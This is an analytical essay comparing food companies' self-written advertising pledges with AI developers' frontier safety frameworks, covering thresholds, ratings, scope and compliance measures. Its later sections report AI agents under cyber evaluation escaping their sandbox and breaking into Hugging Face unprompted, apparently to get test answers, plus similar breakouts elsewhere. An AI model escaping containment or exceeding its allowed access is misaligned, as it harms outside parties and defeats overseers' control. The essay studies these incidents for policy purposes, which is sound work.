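Potvin Kent and colleagues emphasise the second column, where signatories did hardly better than companies that hadn't signed. The change over time is more favourable to the pledge. Healthier products rose from 6.7 to 21.5 percent of signatories' advertisements, while the non-signatories' share stayed almost the same, so a general shift towards healthier advertising can't explain the improvement.

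However, much of the improvement came from McDonald's. The sample contained 8 signatory advertisements for healthier products in 2013 and 40 in 2016. The percentages for McDonald's imply that it accounted for about 17 of the additional 32.

Signatories also advertised more. Although the mix of products had improved, their less healthy advertisements rose 56 percent per programme, from 0.73 (112 in 154 programmes) to 1.13 (146 in 129 programmes). These figures count only the first half-hour of each programme.

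The poor result in 2016 could mean that the criteria were weak or that companies broke them. Potvin Kent and colleagues did not check each company's compliance and say they can't separate the two explanations, but a rough estimate is possible from their figures. The 2016 sample included 32 signatory advertisements for sweets, chocolate and soft drinks, which the signatories had promised not to advertise to children. If all 32 counted as less healthy, removing them leaves 114 less healthy advertisements out of 154, or 74 percent. These apparent breaches therefore account for only a few percentage points of the less healthy share.

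The approved products suggest that the criteria were weak. Ten of the 26 products on the Canadian list were sugary breakfast cereals, including Froot Loops and Lucky Charms. Seven of the eight approved products in the 2016 sample failed the British model. Some uncertainty remains because six companies advertised products that weren't on the list, and the researchers did not test whether those met the criteria.

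Another comparison raises doubts about how much effect the criteria had. In 2016, in programmes where children were 15 to 34.9 percent of the audience and most of the promises did not apply, 81.6 percent of signatories' advertisements were for less healthy products. The difference from 78.5 percent could be due to chance. Companies may have improved their advertising everywhere at once, but the study can't show whether they did because the researchers did not make this comparison for 2013.

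The choice of outside criteria matters too. Potvin Kent and colleagues also applied a stricter model from the Pan American Health Organization, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. A food fails if it has too much fat, saturated fat, trans fat, sodium or free sugars, and it gets no credit for fibre or protein. In 2013, 119 of 120 signatories' advertisements failed this test, and in 2016 all 186 did. A company that had switched from sweets to yoghurt could fairly complain that this test can't detect its progress. The British model did detect progress, but nearly four-fifths of the advertisements still failed it.

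### Shared criteria in the United States

The American programme introduced uniform criteria in 2013 and tightened them in 2020. Jensen and colleagues compared the lists of approved products from before and after the 2020 change, then examined advertising on children's channels in 2021. Their advertising figures exclude restaurants.

Median sugar in the listed sweet snacks fell from 40.5 to 17.1 grams per 100 grams, and the listed yoghurts and savoury snacks also became less sugary. Cereals barely changed, going from 31.3 to 30.8 grams. Jensen and colleagues add that the new criteria may not have caused the reductions, since a new federal food label that shows added sugar came into force at about the same time.

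In 2021 the average child aged 6 to 11 saw 203 of the signatories' advertisements on children's channels. Of these, 99.8 percent were for brands with at least one product on the approved list. Yet the advertised foods had a median score of 47 on the British scale, compared with 72 for the listed foods that companies did not advertise. British rules would have barred companies from advertising the typical food in the first group but not the second.

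The main categories show where the difference came from:

| Category | Share of listed foods | Share of food advertisements seen | Median score, advertised | Median score, not advertised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoghurt | 53% | 2% | 71 | 74 |
| Cereal | 13% | 62% | 46 | 50 |
| Meals | 5% | 20% | 68 | 72 |
| Savoury snacks | 7% | 9% | 38 | none |
| Sweet snacks | 15% | 6% | 32 | 62 |

Within most categories, the foods that companies advertised were only slightly worse than the ones they didn't. The gap between 47 and 72 is large mainly because 87 of the 126 unadvertised foods were yoghurts, while cereals dominated the advertising. Sweet snacks are the exception. Most of the less sugary snacks on the 2020 list weren't advertised on children's channels, and the only brand advertised there had a median of 28.6 grams of added sugar per 100 grams.

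Drinks followed the same pattern. Unsweetened waters made up 60 percent of the listed drinks but less than 0.1 percent of the drink advertisements children saw. A list can therefore look much healthier than the advertising it permits, because companies choose which listed products to promote.

Most of this advertising was for products that exceeded the WHO model's sugar limits for marketing to children. Cereals and sweet snacks made up 69 percent of the food advertisements. At least three-quarters of the advertised cereals had more than 29 grams of added sugar per 100 grams, while the WHO limit is 12.5, and sweet snacks with any sugar are not allowed under the model.

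These figures describe brands, because Nielsen's data do not always identify the product in an advertisement. Jensen and colleagues assumed that companies advertised only listed products, so an advertisement for an unlisted flavour of a listed brand still counted towards the 99.8 percent. Twenty products from one yoghurt brand counted as advertised, even if its advertisements showed only one or two of them. The paper also appears to misprint the number of advertised products, which it gives as 159, or 35 percent of the 245 on the list. Its tables show 86 advertised products, which is 35 percent of 245, and 159 unadvertised ones.

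Powell and colleagues found that the share of signatories' advertisements in children's programmes that were for unhealthy products fell sharply after 2013. Jensen and colleagues do not contradict this, because they measured advertising in only one year and used a different standard. The advertised products may well have improved a good deal while the typical one still failed to meet the British limit.

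### Whether the type of criteria matters

Boyland and colleagues sorted the studies in their review by how each policy classified foods. Of the 14 studies of policies with company-specific criteria, 4 clearly or possibly favoured the policy. So did 7 of the 14 studies of policies with uniform criteria for each food category, and 2 of the 3 studies of policies that used a nutrient profile model.

A critic of company-written criteria would expect this order, but the evidence for it is weak. If the type of criteria made no difference, a gap as large as that between 4 out of 14 and 7 out of 14 would still appear by chance about 44 percent of the time. The groups also mix voluntary pledges with laws. The three nutrient profile studies appear to be the British ones, which all evaluated legally binding rules, and the two favourable results came from Ofcom, the regulator responsible for those rules.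 The favourable results could be due to the criteria, the force of law or both.

The Canadian and American studies are better evidence because they are based on the products themselves. They suggest that shared criteria brought some improvement in Canada but left a wide gap with public health standards in both countries.

### How AI developers define the same danger

AI developers write their own capability thresholds, much as food companies first wrote their own nutrition limits. OpenAI's two thresholds for cyberattacks are far apart. A model can reach "High" by automating either a whole attack or the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis by the monitoring site AI Lab Watch. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, a model at the higher "Critical" threshold can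 discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks with little human direction.

Meta's framework describes a similar attack but adds a condition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes its scenario of a fully automated break-in to a corporate network protected by current best practice. Meta commits to stop development only if the model would "uniquely enable" that scenario. If attackers could already do the same thing with a competitor's model, Meta's model might not meet this condition, but it could still meet OpenAI's High threshold.

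In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then sets each critical capability level at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of those routes. Stelling and colleagues object that the framework doesn't define "severe harm".

Developers that define severe harm define it in widely different ways. For misuse, xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack on a power grid that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would far exceed xAI's threshold but fall below OpenAI's.

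A threshold with precise numbers can still be hard for an outsider to check. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a full generation of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Stelling and colleagues identify this as one of the few quantitative thresholds in any framework. But OpenAI holds most of the information needed to judge how fast its research is moving, and it decides what counts as a generation.

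AI developers have to measure a model's abilities with imperfect tests, whereas a food's contents are on its label. Developers also often write capability thresholds before any model comes close to reaching them. Vague wording is therefore more understandable in these thresholds than in nutrition limits. It is also harder for a developer to fit a threshold to its own products, unless it changes the threshold later.

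Later changes to the criteria can affect a model's risk class. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds. The final framework, published that August, omitted the capability thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that Grok 4's results caused the change, but the model would have received a higher risk class under the draft.

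### Ratings of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard, and published their reasons for all 780 scores. The risk analysis category covers thresholds and the amount of risk a company will accept. The last column gives the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety framework grades for the developers it also assessed.

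| Developer | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk analysis | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | – |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | – |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | – |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | – |
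| Cohere | 8% | 5% | – |

The median overall score was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best provision any company had written for each criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could improve a lot by borrowing from one another. For risk analysis, such a framework would score only 39 percent, the lowest of the four categories, and good thresholds are scarce even among the best frameworks.

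No company documented a process for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on that decision. Google DeepMind got 10 percent because its framework mentions relevant research and information from industry forums. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on quantitative capability thresholds. None scored above 10 percent on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

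SaferAI rated only the published text, so a low score does not show that a company's models are dangerous. A company with careful internal procedures could score badly because it wrote little about them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability, which gives it a reason to write less. A company could also score well with a clear threshold that is far too high, because companies get credit for making a commitment whether or not it is a good one.

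The raters also wrote the standard they applied. They derived their criteria from a 2025 work whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning, so readers can check individual scores. But another team could reasonably have chosen different criteria or weights.

Developers have their own arguments for keeping thresholds narrow or flexible. Cohere leaves out the danger of AI acting autonomously because it considers studies of the subject "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, and that it applies safeguards before a model reaches those levels. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain,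 but object that it leaves outsiders little to check.

Some frameworks have changed since SaferAI rated them. SaferAI scored the policy Anthropic had before the February 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but still below the critical level. This partly addresses the criticism that a single high threshold triggers safeguards too late. In July, the Future of Life Institute still found that updated frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

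### Work on common thresholds

Developers have begun to propose standards for the whole industry. In its February 2026 framework, Anthropic separated the safeguards it recommends for every developer from what it commits to do alone. Its main justification, GovAI reports, is that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Later that year, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before going past each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on a news site. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

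Common thresholds would remove some of the differences between companies and weaken the excuse that a careful developer falls behind a careless one. But the American and Canadian food pledges each applied common criteria to all signatories, and sugary cereals still passed. If developers negotiate AI thresholds among themselves, each has a reason to resist any threshold that its next model would cross. Outside experts would need to help set the thresholds, as well as judge whether developers respect them.

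### An expectation about risk classes

The food studies suggest that outsiders will often put a model in a higher risk class than its developer did. Applying outside criteria reversed most of the food companies' judgements, including those on seven of the eight approved products in the Canadian sample. Outsiders will probably reverse a smaller share of AI developers' judgements, because some developers already classify their models cautiously.

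OpenAI is the clearest example of a company giving its own model a high risk rating. In August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in its Astra model. In September, the company rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A high rating may also impress customers who want a powerful model, while cereal makers have no similar incentive to call their products unhealthy.

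A fair test would count cases, where each case is one model in one risk domain. The developer's published class would go on a simple scale:

1. The model needs no additional safeguards.
2. It needs them before release.
3. It needs them during development, or development must stop.

Outsiders would then classify the same version of the model. Independent assessors could run their own tests and apply their own criteria, or researchers could apply a competitor's published thresholds to the developer's test results. The second method would show the effect of the criteria separately from the quality of the testing. The researchers should use the frameworks in force when the developer gave its rating, since companies keep changing them. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August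 2026.

One possible source of test results is a programme OpenAI announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under it, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. OpenAI selected these groups, so their own ratings would not count as independent here. Researchers could still apply another developer's thresholds to any relevant results the groups publish.

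By the end of 2028, across at least 30 cases from at least four developers, the outside class should be higher than the developer's in at least a quarter. Agreement in at least nine cases out of ten would refute this prediction. If the outside class were truly higher in one case out of four and the cases were independent, 30 cases would produce that much agreement only about 4 percent of the time. The real margin of error is larger because several cases will come from the same developer. A result between the two levels would be inconclusive.

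The direction of the disagreements also matters. If one developer's thresholds are stricter than another's, applying them to the second developer's model may raise its class, but applying the lenient thresholds to the first developer's model may lower its class by as much. Researchers should therefore apply each developer's framework to the other's model. If these swaps lower classes as often as they raise them, the expectation also fails, because the developers would merely disagree about where to set thresholds. If the swaps raise classes clearly more often, that would suggest developers are choosing thresholds that suit their own models, as Kellogg's did when it set a higher sodium limit for one brand of waffle.

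## What the promises leave out

In 2022, only 8 percent of the food advertisements that young American children saw on television ran during children's programmes, and signatories placed less than a third of those. Stricter nutrition criteria would not have affected the other advertisements, because a pledge's criteria apply only to the advertisements it covers.

AI frameworks also have limits on what they cover. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is hard to tell from OpenAI's published framework whether it applied to one of the models involved.

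### How an audience-share threshold works

Most food pledges identify children's programmes by the makeup of the audience:

child-audience share = child viewers ÷ all viewers

If the share reaches the threshold, the programme is in scope. In this invented example, the threshold is 35 percent, and a company has ten advertisements for a sugary cereal that fails the pledge's criteria:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
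|---|---|---|
| Child viewers | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| All viewers | 125,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Child-audience share | 40% | 15% |
| In scope | Yes | No |
| Child viewings of ten advertisements | 500,000 | 3,000,000 |

All ten of a company's advertisements during programme A break the pledge. The company moves them to programme B, which the pledge doesn't cover, and now complies fully. The number of times children see the advertisements rises from 500,000 to 3 million.

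This can happen because the share depends on how many adults are watching as well as how many children. Children aged 2 to 11 make up roughly 12 percent of Americans, so a programme that appealed equally to everyone would have a child-audience share of about 12 percent. To reach 35 percent, children have to be about four times as likely to watch as everyone else:

share = (4 × 12) ÷ (4 × 12 + 88) = 48 ÷ 136 ≈ 35 percent

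A talent show that families watch together will rarely meet the threshold for children's share of the audience, however many children it attracts. Even a 20 percent threshold would require children to be nearly twice as likely to watch as other people.

### How much the threshold missed

The food advertisements that an American child aged 2 to 5 saw in a year can be divided into four groups using the figures in Powell and colleagues. Children's programmes here are those whose audience is at least 35 percent children.

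| | 2013 | Share of total | 2022 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories, children's programmes | 1,238 | 27% | 24 | 2% |
| Signatories, other programmes | 1,489 | 32% | 412 | 40% |
| Non-signatories, children's programmes | 465 | 10% | 59 | 6% |
| Non-signatories, other programmes | 1,419 | 31% | 539 | 52% |

At that threshold, the pledge covers only signatories' advertisements in children's programmes. These fell to 2 percent of the total partly because signatories cut them sharply, which also suggests that the companies kept their promise. But by 2022 the pledge had almost nothing left to reduce, and young children still saw about 1,010 other food advertisements a year.

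The American pledge programme has lowered its threshold to 30 percent, so its scope is now somewhat wider than the table suggests. Lowering it further to 20 percent would still exclude Programme B and most of the food advertisements that children see. In 2022, programmes with a child-audience share of at least 20 percent accounted for 21 percent of the food advertisements that children aged 2 to 5 saw, and 18 percent for those aged 6 to 11.

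The signatories' advertising was also less healthy outside children's programmes. By a rough calculation from the same data, a child aged 2 to 5 saw about 260 of their advertisements for unhealthy food and drink in 2022, not counting restaurants. About 250 of those appeared in programmes below the 35 percent threshold.

There is little sign that signatories moved advertising into family programmes on a large scale, as the invented cereal company did. Between 2013 and 2018, the number of their advertisements that young children saw outside children's programmes fell by 29 percent, compared with 11 percent for non-signatories. If signatories had moved a lot of advertising into family programmes, that number should have fallen by less than it did for non-signatories. Individual companies may have done it, but most of the advertising outside the pledge in 2022 was probably of a kind that the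 pledge had never covered.

Audience share also does not reflect which children see the most advertising. In 2022, Black children aged 2 to 5 saw 1,380 food advertisements and white children of the same age saw 876, excluding advertisements shown only in local markets. Black children watched 25 percent more television but saw 58 percent more food advertisements. All but 29 of the 504 extra advertisements were outside children's programmes.

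### Adults in the audience

The usual defence of audience thresholds is that adults watch too. In programme B, 1.7 million of the 2 million viewers are not children. Keeping the ten cereal advertisements off the programme would prevent 3 million viewings by children, but the company would also lose 17 million viewings by people the pledge was not meant to protect. Without a threshold, a pledge would rule out nearly all television, since most programmes have at least a few child viewers.

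Powell and colleagues want governments to restrict unhealthy food advertising by time of day instead. If programmes A and B both aired at seven in the evening, a ban until nine would apply to both. The ban would cover the hours when children watch most, which in Malaysia were the hours when unhealthy advertising increased under self-regulation. They expect time limits to work better than audience thresholds, but their study did not test a time limit.

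Time limits don't answer the objection about adults. The cereal company would still lose its 17 million other viewings, unless it could reach the same people later in the evening. Time limits are also hard to apply to online video, which people watch whenever they like. A pledge could instead limit the number of child viewers, whatever their share. A limit of 100,000 would exclude the cereal from programme B but allow it in programme A, where half a million child viewings would continue.

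Each of these rules restricts some advertising to adults to give children some protection. A company that writes its own pledge has a reason to choose the rule that costs it least, even if it wants to protect children.

### Ages, packaging and brands

The American pledge stops at age 13, so a programme that is popular with teenagers may not count as children's television. Most signatories promise not to advertise to children under 6, but in 2022 children aged 2 to 5 saw 436 of the signatories' television advertisements, only 6 percent fewer than the 462 that children aged 6 to 11 saw. This is probably because young children watch many of the same programmes as their older siblings and parents.

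The thirteen pledges of 2009 did not cover packaging, brand characters or shop displays. Under such a pledge, a company could stop advertising a cereal during cartoons and keep a cartoon animal on the box, where a child would see it in the supermarket and at breakfast. Television audits don't count any of this, so the large fall in American television advertising is not evidence about marketing on boxes or in shops.

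Brand-only advertisements, like those Ong and colleagues found in Malaysia, are harder to judge because they promote no specific product that a nutrition limit could apply to. In the United States, Powell and colleagues could not find nutritional information for up to 9 percent of the food and drink advertising that children saw, in some cases because the advertising promoted a company in general.

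Restaurant advertisements, which often show no specific dish, cause a similar problem on a larger scale. They made up 47 percent of the food advertising that young American children saw in 2022. A child who sees a fast-food chain's advertisement for apple slices may remember the chain more than the slices, and a nutrition test of the slices can't measure that.

### Online video and influencers

Children have moved to media where a threshold designed for television works poorly. Powell and colleagues cite research that found total screen time grew by 25 percent between 2013 and 2020 among American children up to age 8, and by 21 percent between 2015 and 2021 among those aged 8 to 12.

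An audience-share threshold works only if people can count the audience. They can for a television programme, but a video platform may show different advertisements to each person watching the same video. The platform has more data on who saw which advertisement than a television researcher could collect, but outsiders often can't get it.

It may also be unclear whether an influencer's video is an advertisement. Powell and colleagues cite a finding that two-thirds of popular YouTube videos by child influencers showed food at least once, but the figure doesn't show how many of those appearances were paid marketing. A pledge could cover an appearance that a company paid for, but not one that happened because the child likes a brand of crisps, although the effect on viewers could be much the same.

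Many pledges have covered online advertising for years. The studies that BBB National Programs cites found almost no such advertising on the platforms most popular with children. But a count of conventional advertisements would miss promotion by influencers, who can give a product far more attention than a 30-second advertisement does.

### Companies that never signed

By 2022 non-signatories accounted for 58 percent of the food advertisements that American children aged 2 to 5 saw on television, up from 41 percent in 2013. These children saw far fewer advertisements from both groups over that period, but the number from signatories fell faster.

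Of the 598 non-signatory advertisements that a young child saw in 2022, 319 were for fast food and 106 were for full-service restaurants. Only about 173 came from food and drink manufacturers. Recruiting a few big restaurant chains would therefore have helped more than recruiting the remaining cereal and snack makers. But if the pledge had kept its threshold, new signatories would have had to change little, because nine-tenths of the non-signatories' advertisements appeared outside children's programmes.

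### Which models and uses a framework covers

AI developers also need a rule for what their promises cover, and one option is computing power. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Like audience share, computing power is a convenient substitute for what people care about. A small model trained on a large one's answers can become nearly as capable with much less computing power, so its own training might fall below the limit.

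OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, uses the legal definitions of a frontier model. OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, has no computing-power cutoff. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" unless an earlier safeguards report already addresses the risk.

This rule is better than audience share in one respect, because it depends on the danger itself, but it is much harder for outsiders to apply. Anyone with television ratings can calculate whether a programme reached the 35 percent threshold, whereas OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case.

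Use inside the company is harder to define. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the models developers use internally will usually be more capable than the ones they sell, and may have fewer safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". OpenAI will also choose a version of a model still in development to assess if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

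The Frontier Governance Framework is narrower. It applies to models that OpenAI has "deployed externally, and in some cases internally", and the internal cases involve models that might get around human oversight. The public has few other ways to learn about internal use. California requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but the summaries of those assessments are confidential, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the law.

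A model can also change after its first assessment. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to reassess a model after significantly changing how people can use it, such as by letting customers train it further or releasing its weights. Smaller updates also require reassessment if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This condition is somewhat circular, since OpenAI may have to test an update to discover such an increase. Running inexpensive automatic tests on every update would largely solve the problem.

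Once a developer releases a model's weights, its framework can't control how people modify the model. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have needed fewer than 100 training examples to reverse attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A framework can make a developer think carefully before the release, but it can't require a second assessment of a copy on someone else's computer.

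### Which risks a framework covers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies in full to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI is still researching a separate group of risks, which includes nuclear weapons and AI that acts on its own for long periods.

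OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025 because it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The company still bans political manipulation and investigates misuse, and it argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. This is partly reasonable, but a rule that includes only measurable risks will leave out some dangers, even serious ones, because nobody has found a good test for them.

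The Frontier Governance Framework fills some of these gaps. It covers nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. An accident that killed 200 people would count as severe under one OpenAI document but not the other. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and has not yet set risk levels for it.

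Other frameworks have had different gaps, such as in autonomous AI at Cohere and in cyber thresholds at Anthropic, so the risks a promise covers depend on which company built the model.

Even when a framework names a risk, people can dispute which safeguards it requires. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over safeguards against misalignment, when a model acts against its developer's intentions. In its description of cyber risk, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions models that could bypass the company's controls "in conjunction with" the ability to act alone for long periods. OpenAI said the safeguards weren't required because GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on indirect tests.

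The critics have a good argument from the text. The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" when it describes the risk, but its list of required safeguards for the same threshold calls for protection against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention long-range autonomy. OpenAI can reply that the safeguards exist to address the risk described beside them. Both readings are possible, and OpenAI was interpreting a rule that it also had to follow.

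### Developers with weak frameworks or none

AI also has non-signatories, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and some developers with poorly rated frameworks, such as xAI. Nobody has measured how much dangerous capability or misuse comes from these companies, so AI has no figure comparable to the 58 percent in the food data.

The gap could grow quickly as models improve. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best models with downloadable weights were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that holds, an ability that triggers strict safeguards at a careful developer could be available from a less careful one within about a year. The leading companies' frameworks would then give governments and others time to prepare, which may be valuable, but would not keep the ability from spreading.

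### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in involved several of these boundaries at once. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face without being told to, apparently to find the answers to the test.

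About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit California later filed against OpenAI, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets. The harm was far below what the Preparedness Framework defines as severe, but the intrusion showed that a model can harm outsiders before any customer uses it.

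The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype, so the framework's rule for models that OpenAI plans to deploy externally did not apply to it. The rule for internal agents might have applied, but the framework doesn't make clear whether a model under test counts as "deployed". The rule for models in development would have applied only if OpenAI had forecast a severe risk. The Frontier Governance Framework's clause about getting around oversight might also have covered the prototype, but that clause applies only "in some cases".

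OpenAI had anticipated this type of danger in its Preparedness Framework, which warns that a model able to bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services" could make every other risk harder to manage (a sandbox is an isolated environment for running software). But the framework ties its safeguards against misaligned models to large-scale internal deployment, and a reader can't tell whether an evaluation with hundreds of agents would qualify.

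The evaluation procedure added to the risk. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, to find out what a malicious user could achieve. This makes the results more reliable, but the tested model is less restrained than the one customers get. Audits of food pledges don't have this problem, because measuring the sugar in a cereal is not dangerous.

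OpenAI has since acknowledged, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every training run and other use of models with tools. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in evaluations or in training by trial and error. It also wants an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

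Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the changes to its safety rules as part of a broader tightening, not only a reaction to the break-in. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which has separate sections on containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and protecting against misuse after release.

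A clearer scope might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had already tried to isolate the models and the isolation failed. The case is good evidence that the framework's boundaries were unclear where a serious incident happened, but weaker evidence that the unclear boundaries caused the incident.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed comparable breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has also reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models from OpenAI and another developer in networks built to imitate real ones, and that in some cases the models went beyond the limits of the test. Testing therefore looks like a common setting for such incidents, although companies that disclose nothing may have had just as many in other settings.

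### An expectation about reported incidents

More than half of the serious incidents that developers report by the end of 2028 under the new laws in California, New York and Illinois will probably involve a use, a risk or a company that no framework clearly covered.

Two researchers, working separately, should compare each incident with the developer's framework in force at the time. The framework clearly covered the incident if both conclude from its text that it applied to the model, how people were using the model, and the type of harm. Coverage was not clear if they disagree or if the answer depends on the developer's own judgement. The July 2026 break-in should not count, because it helped inspire the prediction.

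The test needs at least 20 incidents. If the true share were 70 percent and the incidents were independent, the share in a sample of 20 would fall below half only about 2 percent of the time. The states would also have to release enough detail, since developers send their reports to officials, not to the public.

The laws make the prediction harder to confirm. They apply mainly to large developers, which must publish frameworks, so companies without one will rarely appear in the count. Arnold and Llerena also argue that the July break-in may not have met the laws' shared definition of a reportable incident, which mostly requires actual harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and says that California's law expressly excludes such evaluations. The wording that Arnold and Llerena quote excludes only evaluations designed to elicit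 the deceptive behaviour in question, which this one apparently was not. Either way, many incidents during testing may never be counted. A share below half should still count as a refutation, because these limits are known in advance.

Court records could provide a second count. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI developer had identified the same challenge and that OpenAI had been transparent about it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the details become public, researchers could sort these incidents in the same way, but should report them separately because they come from one company.

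A high share of incidents outside the frameworks' scope might only mean that most AI activity takes place there, just as most food advertising on American television fell outside the scope of the pledges. It would not show that the frameworks prevent incidents within their scope. A low share could be a welcome result of developers extending their frameworks to testing and internal use before 2028. Researchers could check for this by sorting the same incidents again using the frameworks that were in force in July 2026.

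## How food companies' compliance was measured and what outside audits found

Advertisements that a pledge does not restrict can still raise its published compliance rate. Range and Fentonmiller (2025), in *Children’s Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative Annual Report 2024*, reported a television compliance rate of 99.4 percent for the American pledge. They counted an advertisement as compliant if the food met the nutrition criteria or if children under 13 made up less than 30 percent of the audience, so an advertisement for sweets during a late-night talk show counts as compliant.

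Outside researchers have mostly studied how much unhealthy food advertising children see, and their results look much worse for the industry. A few have also checked companies' own reports against broadcast records. In Australia, one company admitted to "occasions" when its advertisement had run in children's viewing time by mistake, and auditors found 139 such occasions in two months.

### How the American programme checks its signatories

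Range and Fentonmiller are the vice president and senior counsel of the programme they report on. Every signatory agrees by contract to let BBB National Programs monitor it, and submits a yearly report on its own advertising to children. To check television, the staff licensed Nielsen's national audience data for two quarters of 2024 and looked for advertisements for unapproved foods that ran when children made up at least 30 percent of the measured audience. These came to 0.6 percent of all the signatories' advertisements, and no company's compliance rate was below 98.8 percent.

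Companies buy most television slots long before the broadcast, and their compliance with the pledge depends on the audience they expected when they bought the slot. If an episode of an adult programme happens to attract many children, the advertiser has not broken its promise. Range and Fentonmiller counted these cases as failures anyway, so actual breaches were probably rarer than 0.6 percent.

But the 99.4 percent is not a compliance rate in the usual sense, because it includes advertisements outside the pledge's scope. Suppose signatories run 1,000 advertisements, 980 of them in programmes for adults and 20 in children's programmes. If 6 of those 20 are for unapproved foods, the two rates are:

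published rate = (1,000 − 6) ÷ 1,000 = 99.4 percent

rate within the pledge's scope = (20 − 6) ÷ 20 = 70 percent

The published rate alone can't show whether the rate within scope was 70 percent or 99.

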